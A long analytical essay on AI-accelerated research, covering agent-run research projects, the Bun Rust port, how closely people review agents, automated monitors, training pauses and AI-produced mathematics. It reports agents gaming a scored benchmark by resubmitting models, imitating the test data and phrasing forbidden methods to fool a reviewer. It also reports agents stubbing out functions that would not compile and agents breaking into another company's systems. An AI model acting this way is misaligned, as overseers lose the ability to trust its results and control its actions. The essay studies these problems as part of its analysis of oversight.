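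McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands relative to its safety policy. In a separate essay from the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI laws and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic is taking.

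Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by including a few ratios in the promised analysis, such as how much faster its research compute grew after October 2025 than before, and what share of the yearly gain on its index comes from training compute. It could also repeat METR's calculation in a year, when the public will have used the models that are now secret and independent groups will have tested them.

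## Research done by agents under human supervision

Three projects from 2026 show what happens when people hand agents nearly all of a project, which company-wide figures can't show. Two were in AI research and one was in general software work. In the first, the agents did all the engineering but failed at the research. In the other two, the agents succeeded, and people read only a small part of the agents' output.

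### Two open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The original authors had spent months on the same questions and could judge the answers in detail.

One research question was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a different kind of data than it was meant for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, credit for rented chips, and web access.

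People did little during the runs. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The research questions contained no hints about promising approaches. The agents surveyed earlier work, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the problem to a missing directory. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

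The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the first tests failed, and settled for negative results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed itself after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal existed, which one author called "a huge leap".

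The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

On these questions, a great deal of engineering did not make up for poor judgement about what to try next. It isn't clear how much human judgement would have been enough. An author who checked the agent's work for an hour on the second day might have sent it back to a better idea, but the experiment excluded people by design. Repeating it with one hour of an author's time each day would show how much that supervision helps.

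Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the drafts, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. The team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own agent software. That agent found better data but failed in much the same way, and it spent the $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic limits what that model will do on such research.

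### Ten problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents problems whose solutions a program could score. Each problem was to reduce one alignment failure, an unwanted behaviour in a model such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief. For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and shared it with the others.

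The score combines results from three to five benchmarks. Each result is the percentage by which the method closes the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score is the geometric mean of these percentages, which multiplies them and takes the root, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

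People chose the failures and the rules and kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. An AI monitor read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

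Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers, unlike the agents, could not see a score and try again. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts. If chance moves each score by about 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 5 points better than it is.

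The agents could make so many attempts because they were cheap to run. Five agents working for 48 hours at roughly $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model use, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

In a comparison that bears more directly on research taste, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, so on these problems the agents did not need people to suggest a method. People still had to choose good measures, because when agents worked towards only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

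The agents also worked on a model close to commercial use. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With the best set, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the behaviours that the agent was trying to fix, so this doesn't show that the agent's version was nearly as safe overall as the released model.

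The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier Anthropic project with a similar outcome. Nine agents closed 97% of a measured performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

### A million lines in eleven days

The third project was general software work, not research. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Sumner, who created Bun, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how agents translated the program's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted the change because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

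Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before using it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. At least two other agents reviewed each change. They were told to find faults and saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. One reviewer caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

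Sumner watched the work, and when something went wrong he usually had the agents' instructions changed instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, for example, the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that affected the shared files. Later, when they were told to make everything compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones.

The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the remaining time went into making the new code compile and pass Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. The developers had written the tests in a third language, so the same tests worked on the new version without changes. Once every test passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the code.

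The change added over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed 2,000 hours to read it, about a year of full-time work. Sumner read some of the agents' output, but tests and AI reviewers replaced most of this reading.

He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. If each works 230 days a year, that is 690 days of work. He spent 11, so the task speed-up was about 63. The model use cost roughly $165,000. But he says the team would never have done the port by hand and would have gone on fixing bugs one at a time. The value uplift is therefore probably much smaller than the task speed-up, as it was for the researcher's dashboard.

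Sumner works for the company that sells the model, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released Claude Code program. This confirms that the new version is in wide use, but not that it has fewer faults. After the merge, automated tests with unusual inputs led to around 15 more proposed fixes, which people review.

### What the successes have in common

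| Project | What people did | What judged the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two research questions | Worded the questions, set budgets | The original authors | Both rejected |
| Ten alignment failures | Chose the failures, measures and rules | Benchmarks, one of them hidden | Improvement on all ten |
| Bun port | Set the rules, watched, adjusted instructions | Existing tests and AI reviewers | In use |

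In both successes, people set the target in advance and a program could quickly measure how close each attempt came. The agents could try many ideas and keep what worked, so they did not have to know beforehand which ideas were good.

The agents that failed also received plenty of feedback, so feedback alone was not enough. A failing test identifies a specific problem to fix, but a verdict of "weak reject" doesn't show which weakness matters most or what to try instead. The AI reviews of the two research papers listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

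People had also done much of the work before the agents started. Bun's developers had been building the program since 2021, and other researchers had created the benchmarks for deception and similar failures. The speed-ups exclude this earlier work. A project without such tests would need somebody to write them first.

The researcher with the easy and hard texts can't give an agent "find out whether the 1% is real" as a target to optimise. But once she suspects that text length explains the result, she can ask it to train a model on texts sorted by length and compare the scores. She has turned part of an open question into a well-specified task. If agents can do nearly all such tasks, the pace of research may depend on how quickly people can turn open questions into them, and on whether AI learns to do that too.

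### How closely people watch their agents

In most everyday use, the person who gave the agent its task is the main safeguard, and nobody sets up a hidden benchmark or a million checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to measure how much freedom people give agents. The Claude Code data cover users in general, not only researchers.

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, and people grant 93% of these requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Users can also let the agent approve everything itself. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.

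Both trends could occur if people learn to intervene when something looks wrong instead of checking each step. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks, which need more correction. The 93% approval rate could mean either that the requests are nearly always reasonable or that people click "yes" without reading them. Mixing a few plainly bad requests in with the real ones would help show which explanation is right.

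The Decoder reports that the median stretch of agent work between a person's messages lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed. But the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Research agents' days-long runs are among the longest stretches, where people have the fewest natural chances to intervene.

### What it would take to check 30,000 agents

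Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 agents at once, which shows how far such work can exceed what people can read. If the agents run day and night, they work 720,000 hours a day. If each hour yields one page that somebody might want to check, they produce 720,000 such pages a day. A reviewer who needs two minutes a page and can concentrate for four hours a day reads 120 pages a day.

| Share of pages read | Reviewers needed | Chance of catching a fault on one page | Chance of catching a fault repeated on 100 pages |
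|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 60 | 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 600 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 6,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns assume that reviewers recognise every fault on the pages they read, which is optimistic. Even under that assumption, a small team can find common faults but will miss nearly all rare ones. The number of pages is a guess, and reviewers could skip work that affects no decision. If only one page in twenty affects a decision, 300 people could read all of those pages.

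The share that people read is a choice, and it can limit the speed of research as firmly as a shortage of chips. A company with 60 reviewers that insisted on reading 10% of the pages could run only 3,000 agents instead of 30,000. If it accepted 1%, it could run all of them. (At some software firms, human review of agents' code has already become the slow step.)

Anthropic relies mostly on automated checks to catch dangerous behaviour by its agents. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and an automated monitor blocked about 690 of them a day. People could review all the blocked decisions. At five minutes each, that would take 57 hours a day, or about 14 reviewers. Reviewing all billion decisions for one second each would take more than 2,200 reviewers. Only about 50 transcripts a week reach people,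 far fewer than even a small team could read.

### Pauses as a cost in time

Companies also slowed their own research in 2026 by stopping work after agents acted outside their permissions. OpenAI paused some training when it discovered that its agents had broken into another company's systems, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

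In late September, after a further incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, reported that OpenAI set no date for resuming training and would do so only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It also searched its records for similar incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found, in August, an incident from January. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken about 85 people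 a full year, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the work.

Stopping all research for two weeks would lose about 4% of a year's work. A company that AI had made twice as fast would still progress 1.92 times as fast as before over that year. The actual loss was probably smaller, because other work continued. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, for example, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Net computing use fell by only about 9% of what the Astra experiments had used, though the replacement work may have been less valuable.

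So far, the losses from pauses of this length have been small compared with the gains from AI. They would matter more if the pauses became routine. A two-week pause every two months would take up nearly a quarter of the year, and researchers would lose more time restarting interrupted projects.

Safety work also takes a more regular share of computing power. In a sample week in July, it used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the part that AI itself used. Soni adds that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

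### Whether checks can run without people

One argument for automating checks is that people do them badly when there are too many. Willison thinks it is better to let software approve an agent's actions than to ask people to click "OK" every few steps, because they get tired of it. He also notes that automatic approval would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses.

AI can also find faults that earlier checks missed. Anthropic estimated that its AI code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai before they reached users. Anthropic also notes that agents' success rate on a benchmark for reproducing a paper's results from its code and data rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

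In the study of alignment failures, an AI monitor reviewed the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some planned how to describe a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it. The researchers did not report any method from these 39 attempts.

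The monitor caught these 39 cases but may have missed others. People could estimate how many by reading a random sample of the remaining attempts. If they read 100 and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the true rate among those attempts was below about 3%. If they read 300 and found none, they could be equally confident that it was below about 1%. The sample needed is about the same whether agents made 1,600 attempts or 16 million. Checking the monitor this way therefore takes people far less time than checking all the work themselves, which is one of the better arguments that oversight need not slow research much.

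But people still have to make sure the check is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety filter that did not run on one stream of Anthropic's data from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filter and the record of what it would have flagged, so the gap did not show up in the usual logs. Sumner guarded against this kind of failure by confirming that Bun's tests were running before he trusted the result. Confirming this takes little time, but someone has to be responsible for it.

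A deeper objection is that some research is hard to judge at all. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even without cheating, agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. They haven't measured this risk, but Chen and colleagues accept that their success may not carry over to research that is hard to judge.

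Auditing a sample also fails here. If the AI monitor and the human readers both assume that easy texts explain the 1% improvement, neither will look for the effect of text length. They would then read 300 results and find no faults of this kind, however many there were.

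## Whether people understand what AI produces, and whether research needs them to

Someone who understands how training works might suspect that text length explains the 1% improvement, even if text length isn't on any list of known faults. Understanding therefore makes research more reliable, though some researchers argue that it also limits how fast research can go.

They argue that somebody has to understand the last experiment to choose the next one well, and that people absorb new results at a roughly fixed rate. They conclude that if AI produces results faster than that, more and more results will pile up that nobody can build on, and producing even more will help little.

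Suppose the researcher with the easy and hard texts needs a day to understand a result well enough to plan from it, so she can absorb five a week. If her agents produce 20 a week, she falls behind by 15, or nearly 700 in a working year. But she may not need to understand them all. If only one in ten affects what she does next, she has two a week to study and plenty of time left. In general, if she can absorb A results a week and needs to understand a share q of what her agents produce, they can usefully produce A/q results a week. With these figures that is 5/0.1, or 50. (She also needs a way to tell which results belong to the tenth that matters.)

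### Learning while AI writes the code

People usually come to understand part of a result by producing it. A researcher who writes her own program to sort texts finds out how it handles very short or badly formatted ones. If an agent writes the program, she has to find this out separately or not know it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much people learn when AI helps them write code. The trial involved general software work, not research. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least once a week for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other worked without AI. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the instructions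 encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the quiz, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score, though Anthropic, where the study originated, describes it as scoring 17% lower. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People who coded by hand had run into more errors during the task, including some caused by misunderstanding Trio, and had to solve them alone.

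The scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants into six groups:

| How participants used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
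| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as those who coded by hand. The twelve who relied on AI to do the work averaged 33%. The two groups took about the same time, 23 and 24 minutes, so understanding the code did not slow the first group down. Only the four who handed everything to AI from the start saved much time, with a task speed-up of about 1.3 over coding by hand.

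These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use AI, so better programmers may have asked better questions. A trial that randomly assigned some people to ask for explanations would show whether doing so helps.

The overall gap in quiz scores is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. But they took the quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic notes that the scores may not predict long-term learning. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people slower and less capable. The trial doesn't prove that AI made them slower. The assistant in the trial was a chatbot in a sidebar, and people who hand a whole task to an agent probably see even less of the code.

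Later research has not settled the question. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a field study from June 2026, found that newer groups of learners practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with using AI. But it notes that its data can't show that AI caused the change, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for evidence of cause. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand less of their thinking to an AI assistant when feedback makes them reflect on how they are working. If so, the loss of understanding depends partly on how companies design the tools.

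There is much less evidence from research itself. The computational biologist JangKeun Kim logged 243 sessions of work with AI over six weeks. He drafted emails and wrote code much faster, but the gain largely disappeared when he had to understand complex results. He hypothesizes that people reach a "cognitive bottleneck" when AI produces more than they can take in. His results fit the argument, but they come from one person, who timed and judged his own work.

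This evidence suggests that people don't automatically understand the results they produce with AI, and that AI has so far done little to shorten the time it takes to read them afterwards. The evidence doesn't show how many results a researcher needs to understand.

### What publication records show

A whole field can also fail to keep up with the papers it produces. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this began long before language models. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures scientific progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, in 1970 about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes had appeared in the previous 20 years, and by 2015 only about half had. Papers that displace earlier work have also become a smaller share of all papers.

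Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a tool which speeds up scientific production may do little for scientific progress or even slow it. They compare using such a tool to adding lanes to a road that leads to a toll booth. They accept that every measure of progress has flaws. For instance, one measure of how disruptive a paper is doesn't identify AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive.

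Their explanation relies partly on work by Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes a lot of papers, scientists pay more attention to papers that are already famous, so new ideas have trouble getting noticed. This supports the claim that people absorb results at a limited rate, although Chu and Evans measured citations, and people can cite a paper without understanding it.

Slow progress has other possible explanations. Scientists may have already answered the easier questions, though Narayanan and Kapoor find this unconvincing because new tools and fields keep bringing more easy questions within reach. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points to approvals, training and peer review, which would slow science even if everyone understood every paper immediately.

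AI use is associated with higher output. The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Hao and colleagues, covers 41 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and was published in Nature in 2026. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that research using AI covered a narrower range of topics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI more often solve known problems than raise new ones.

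These are correlations, and scientists who adopt AI may have larger teams, more money or more ambition, any of which would raise their output anyway. Most of the period studied predates language models. The AI in these papers is mainly conventional machine learning, which finds patterns in large datasets, so scientists who use it have a reason to choose topics that already have plenty of data. An agent that reads papers and writes code might not narrow research in the same way.

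Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, examined more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They found that authors who began using language models went on to post more papers. Here too, some of the rise may have another cause, because people may turn to a writing tool when they have a lot of results to write up. The study also found that polished writing has become a less reliable sign of good work, so readers have lost one quick way of choosing what to read.

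Narayanan and Kapoor observe that some AI researchers put their names on close to 100 papers a year. That is one every two or three working days, too fast for a person to have thought deeply about each paper, whoever wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the pace of actual progress seemed mostly flat, but they wrote this before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

The publication records are therefore good evidence that output can grow much faster than progress, but much weaker evidence that a lack of understanding is the reason. A commenter on the essay also objected that the AI it discusses is much like the language models of July 2025, while people who predict rapid progress have far more capable systems in mind. Such systems arrived in mathematics a little over a year later.

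### Mathematics as a test case

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and many concern famous problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that one of the manuscripts, on the Riemann hypothesis, would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

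At three hours each, 722 manuscripts would take about 90 days of continuous computing, though OpenAI could finish much sooner by using many machines. If an expert needed two weeks to understand each one, which is a guess, one person would need about 30 years for the whole set. Hundreds of mathematicians could read different papers at the same time, but understanding the papers would still be much slower than producing them.

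Mathematics is a useful test because people can be certain that a result is true without understanding why. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check every step. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that 300 of the results, about 42%, have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, because a sign error in one ruined an argument that the other two depended on.

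AI has also made such checks much faster. The mathematician Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but referees spent years on his proof and could not certify it. He and others then translated it into a form a computer could check, which took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The translation can make people more certain of the theorem, but because it is 13 million lines long, it will teach them very little about it.

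Mathematicians who tried to read OpenAI's work often learned little from it. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but gained almost no understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

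Even a computer-checked proof can give misleading certainty. OpenAI published a Lean version alongside the Navier–Stokes paper, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer checked a different proof from the one mathematicians were struggling to understand.

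Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and the best-known critic, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that the field was moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance of them. Yisu (2026), in *AI × LEARNING*, concludes from the lecture that the slow human work of verifying and absorbing proofs is now scarce. In October, Tao went further and said that blindly optimising problem-solving was now "actively harmful" to mathematics. He compares open problems to lighthouses that mathematicians steer by, and says the ideas they find along the way, including in failed attempts, are often worth more than the solution. In a remark that Willison quotes, he describes good open problems as a resource that people are now using up without renewing.

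Something similar has happened without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how William Thurston, as a young mathematician, proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field. Graduate students heard that he was "cleaning it out". Many interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, not for understanding other people's. Thurston thought neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed. His story is one person's memory of one field, but it shows how solving problems quickly could slow later work.

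Critics also object to OpenAI for reasons other than understanding, including its secrecy, its racing against people who were close to a solution, and the harm to young mathematicians who may lose years of work. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that this harm is one of Tao's main worries. These may be good reasons to behave differently, but a race for credit doesn't make a proof harder to understand. Mathematicians also have careers and reputations at stake, which gives them a reason to doubt the value of proofs by machines.

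It is also too early to judge how much people will learn. Experts normally take months or years to check a major proof, and these reactions came within weeks. Some of the papers may be no harder than other new work in their fields once someone has explained them well.

### Whether science needs to understand what it uses

People can object to each step of the argument from understanding. Researchers may need to understand only a small share of results, which would make q smaller in the formula A/q. AI may help them absorb results faster, which would make A larger. Or AI may choose the next step itself, which would make q zero.

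Science already relies on many results that few people understand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computation too large for anyone to follow by hand. Mathematicians can use the theorem without knowing the details of the computation. Researchers who train language models likewise use software whose inner workings they have never studied, and this rarely slows their work.

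AlphaFold is a more recent case. According to Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, the economists Hill and Stein found that research on proteins with previously unsolved structures increased considerably within a few years of AlphaFold's release. Biologists used the predicted shapes to plan experiments on what the proteins do, and didn't need to know how the model had predicted them. They soon reached other bottlenecks, though, because a protein's shape was only one step towards what they wanted to know.

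This evidence suggests that researchers can often choose the next experiment without understanding the last one, as long as its result is reliable. But relying on someone else's result usually works because somebody understands it and can say where it stops applying. If nobody does, people may use it in a case where it fails.

Scientists can also keep a wrong theory because it predicts well. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Earth-centred model of the universe, which astronomers kept accurate by adding more and more small circles to the planets' paths. Better predictions alone would never have led them to put the Sun at the centre. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained an AI model on 10 million orbits. It became very good at predicting orbits but did not learn the law of gravity behind them. Such a model would be useful for most everyday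 purposes but unreliable for anything new.

The share of results that people need to understand therefore depends on the field. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that pure mathematics is an extreme case, because understanding is its main product. In weather forecasting or the search for new materials, people mostly want something that works. Much AI research resembles these fields, since a company can test whether a model has improved without knowing why. So the reaction to the 722 manuscripts probably overstates how much a lack of understanding would slow AI research. Research on whether a model is safe is closer to mathematics, because a model could pass every test for reasons that no longer hold once people start using it.

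The claim that people absorb results at a fixed rate is also open to doubt, because AI can explain results as well as produce them. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who asked for explanations did about as well on the quiz as those who worked by hand. Some of the trouble with AI proofs is bad writing. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that an earlier OpenAI proof in his specialty spent many words on routine preparation, then introduced the main idea deep in the paper without comment. He wishes OpenAI had used a couple more prompts to clean it up.

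People can also learn quickly from some of AI's results. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, people had adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture. But this was a single result with the attention of a whole field, so it doesn't show that mathematicians could do the same with hundreds at once.

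However, an explanation can leave people feeling that they understand something when they don't, as Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. If the researcher asks an agent why sorting helped, it may give her a clear, plausible but wrong explanation, that models learn better from easy texts first. She would then take ten minutes instead of a day to absorb the result, but would misunderstand it. Kim could also have asked his AI tools to explain the complex results, yet he still found little gain in speed.

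OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. It could instead test how much explanations help by choosing half of the 372 families at random, paying for clear rewrites of them, and counting how often people build on each half over the next two years. If mathematicians used the rewritten half three times as often, the main problem would have been the writing. If they used both halves equally rarely, better explanations would not be enough.

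### If AI chooses the next step

The argument assumes that a person chooses the next experiment. If AI chose it, people could fall far behind without slowing the research. The agents could keep using their own results, as OpenAI's model may already be able to do in mathematics.

Agents can't yet reliably choose good research directions. They did so on Chen and colleagues' alignment problems, where people had given them a score to improve, but not on Kirgis and colleagues' open questions. People still direct the research at Anthropic, though METR saw no significant bottlenecks there for the coming year.

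AI might also make progress without anyone, including the AI, understanding why a method works, by trying everything. An agent that doesn't know why sorting helps could test sorting by difficulty, length, topic and twenty other properties, and keep whatever scores best. This works when experiments take little compute. As long as compute is scarce, understanding helps people and agents equally by reducing the number of experiments they need. The researcher, for example, has thirty ideas and enough compute to test three, so an explanation that rules out most of the thirty would be very useful to her.

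Tao suggests another reason why human understanding may continue to matter for speed. In a lecture described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he says that AI owes its success in mathematics to mature theories and textbooks. People wrote these after digesting earlier results, often over decades. If people stop doing this, AI systems may eventually have less well-organised material to learn from. However, AI systems may learn to organise their own results, though nobody has tested how well they can do this.

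Even if AI learns to choose well, people could oversee research only as far as they understand it. They can't judge whether a line of research is safe or worthwhile if they don't know what it has found. They could choose to limit the speed of research again by insisting on understanding each important result before the work continues.

In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is holding it back until its members are convinced it is correct. Someone who read 20 pages each working day would need almost three months to read it once. Mathematicians outside OpenAI have to wait for the committee, but OpenAI could let its model use the result today.
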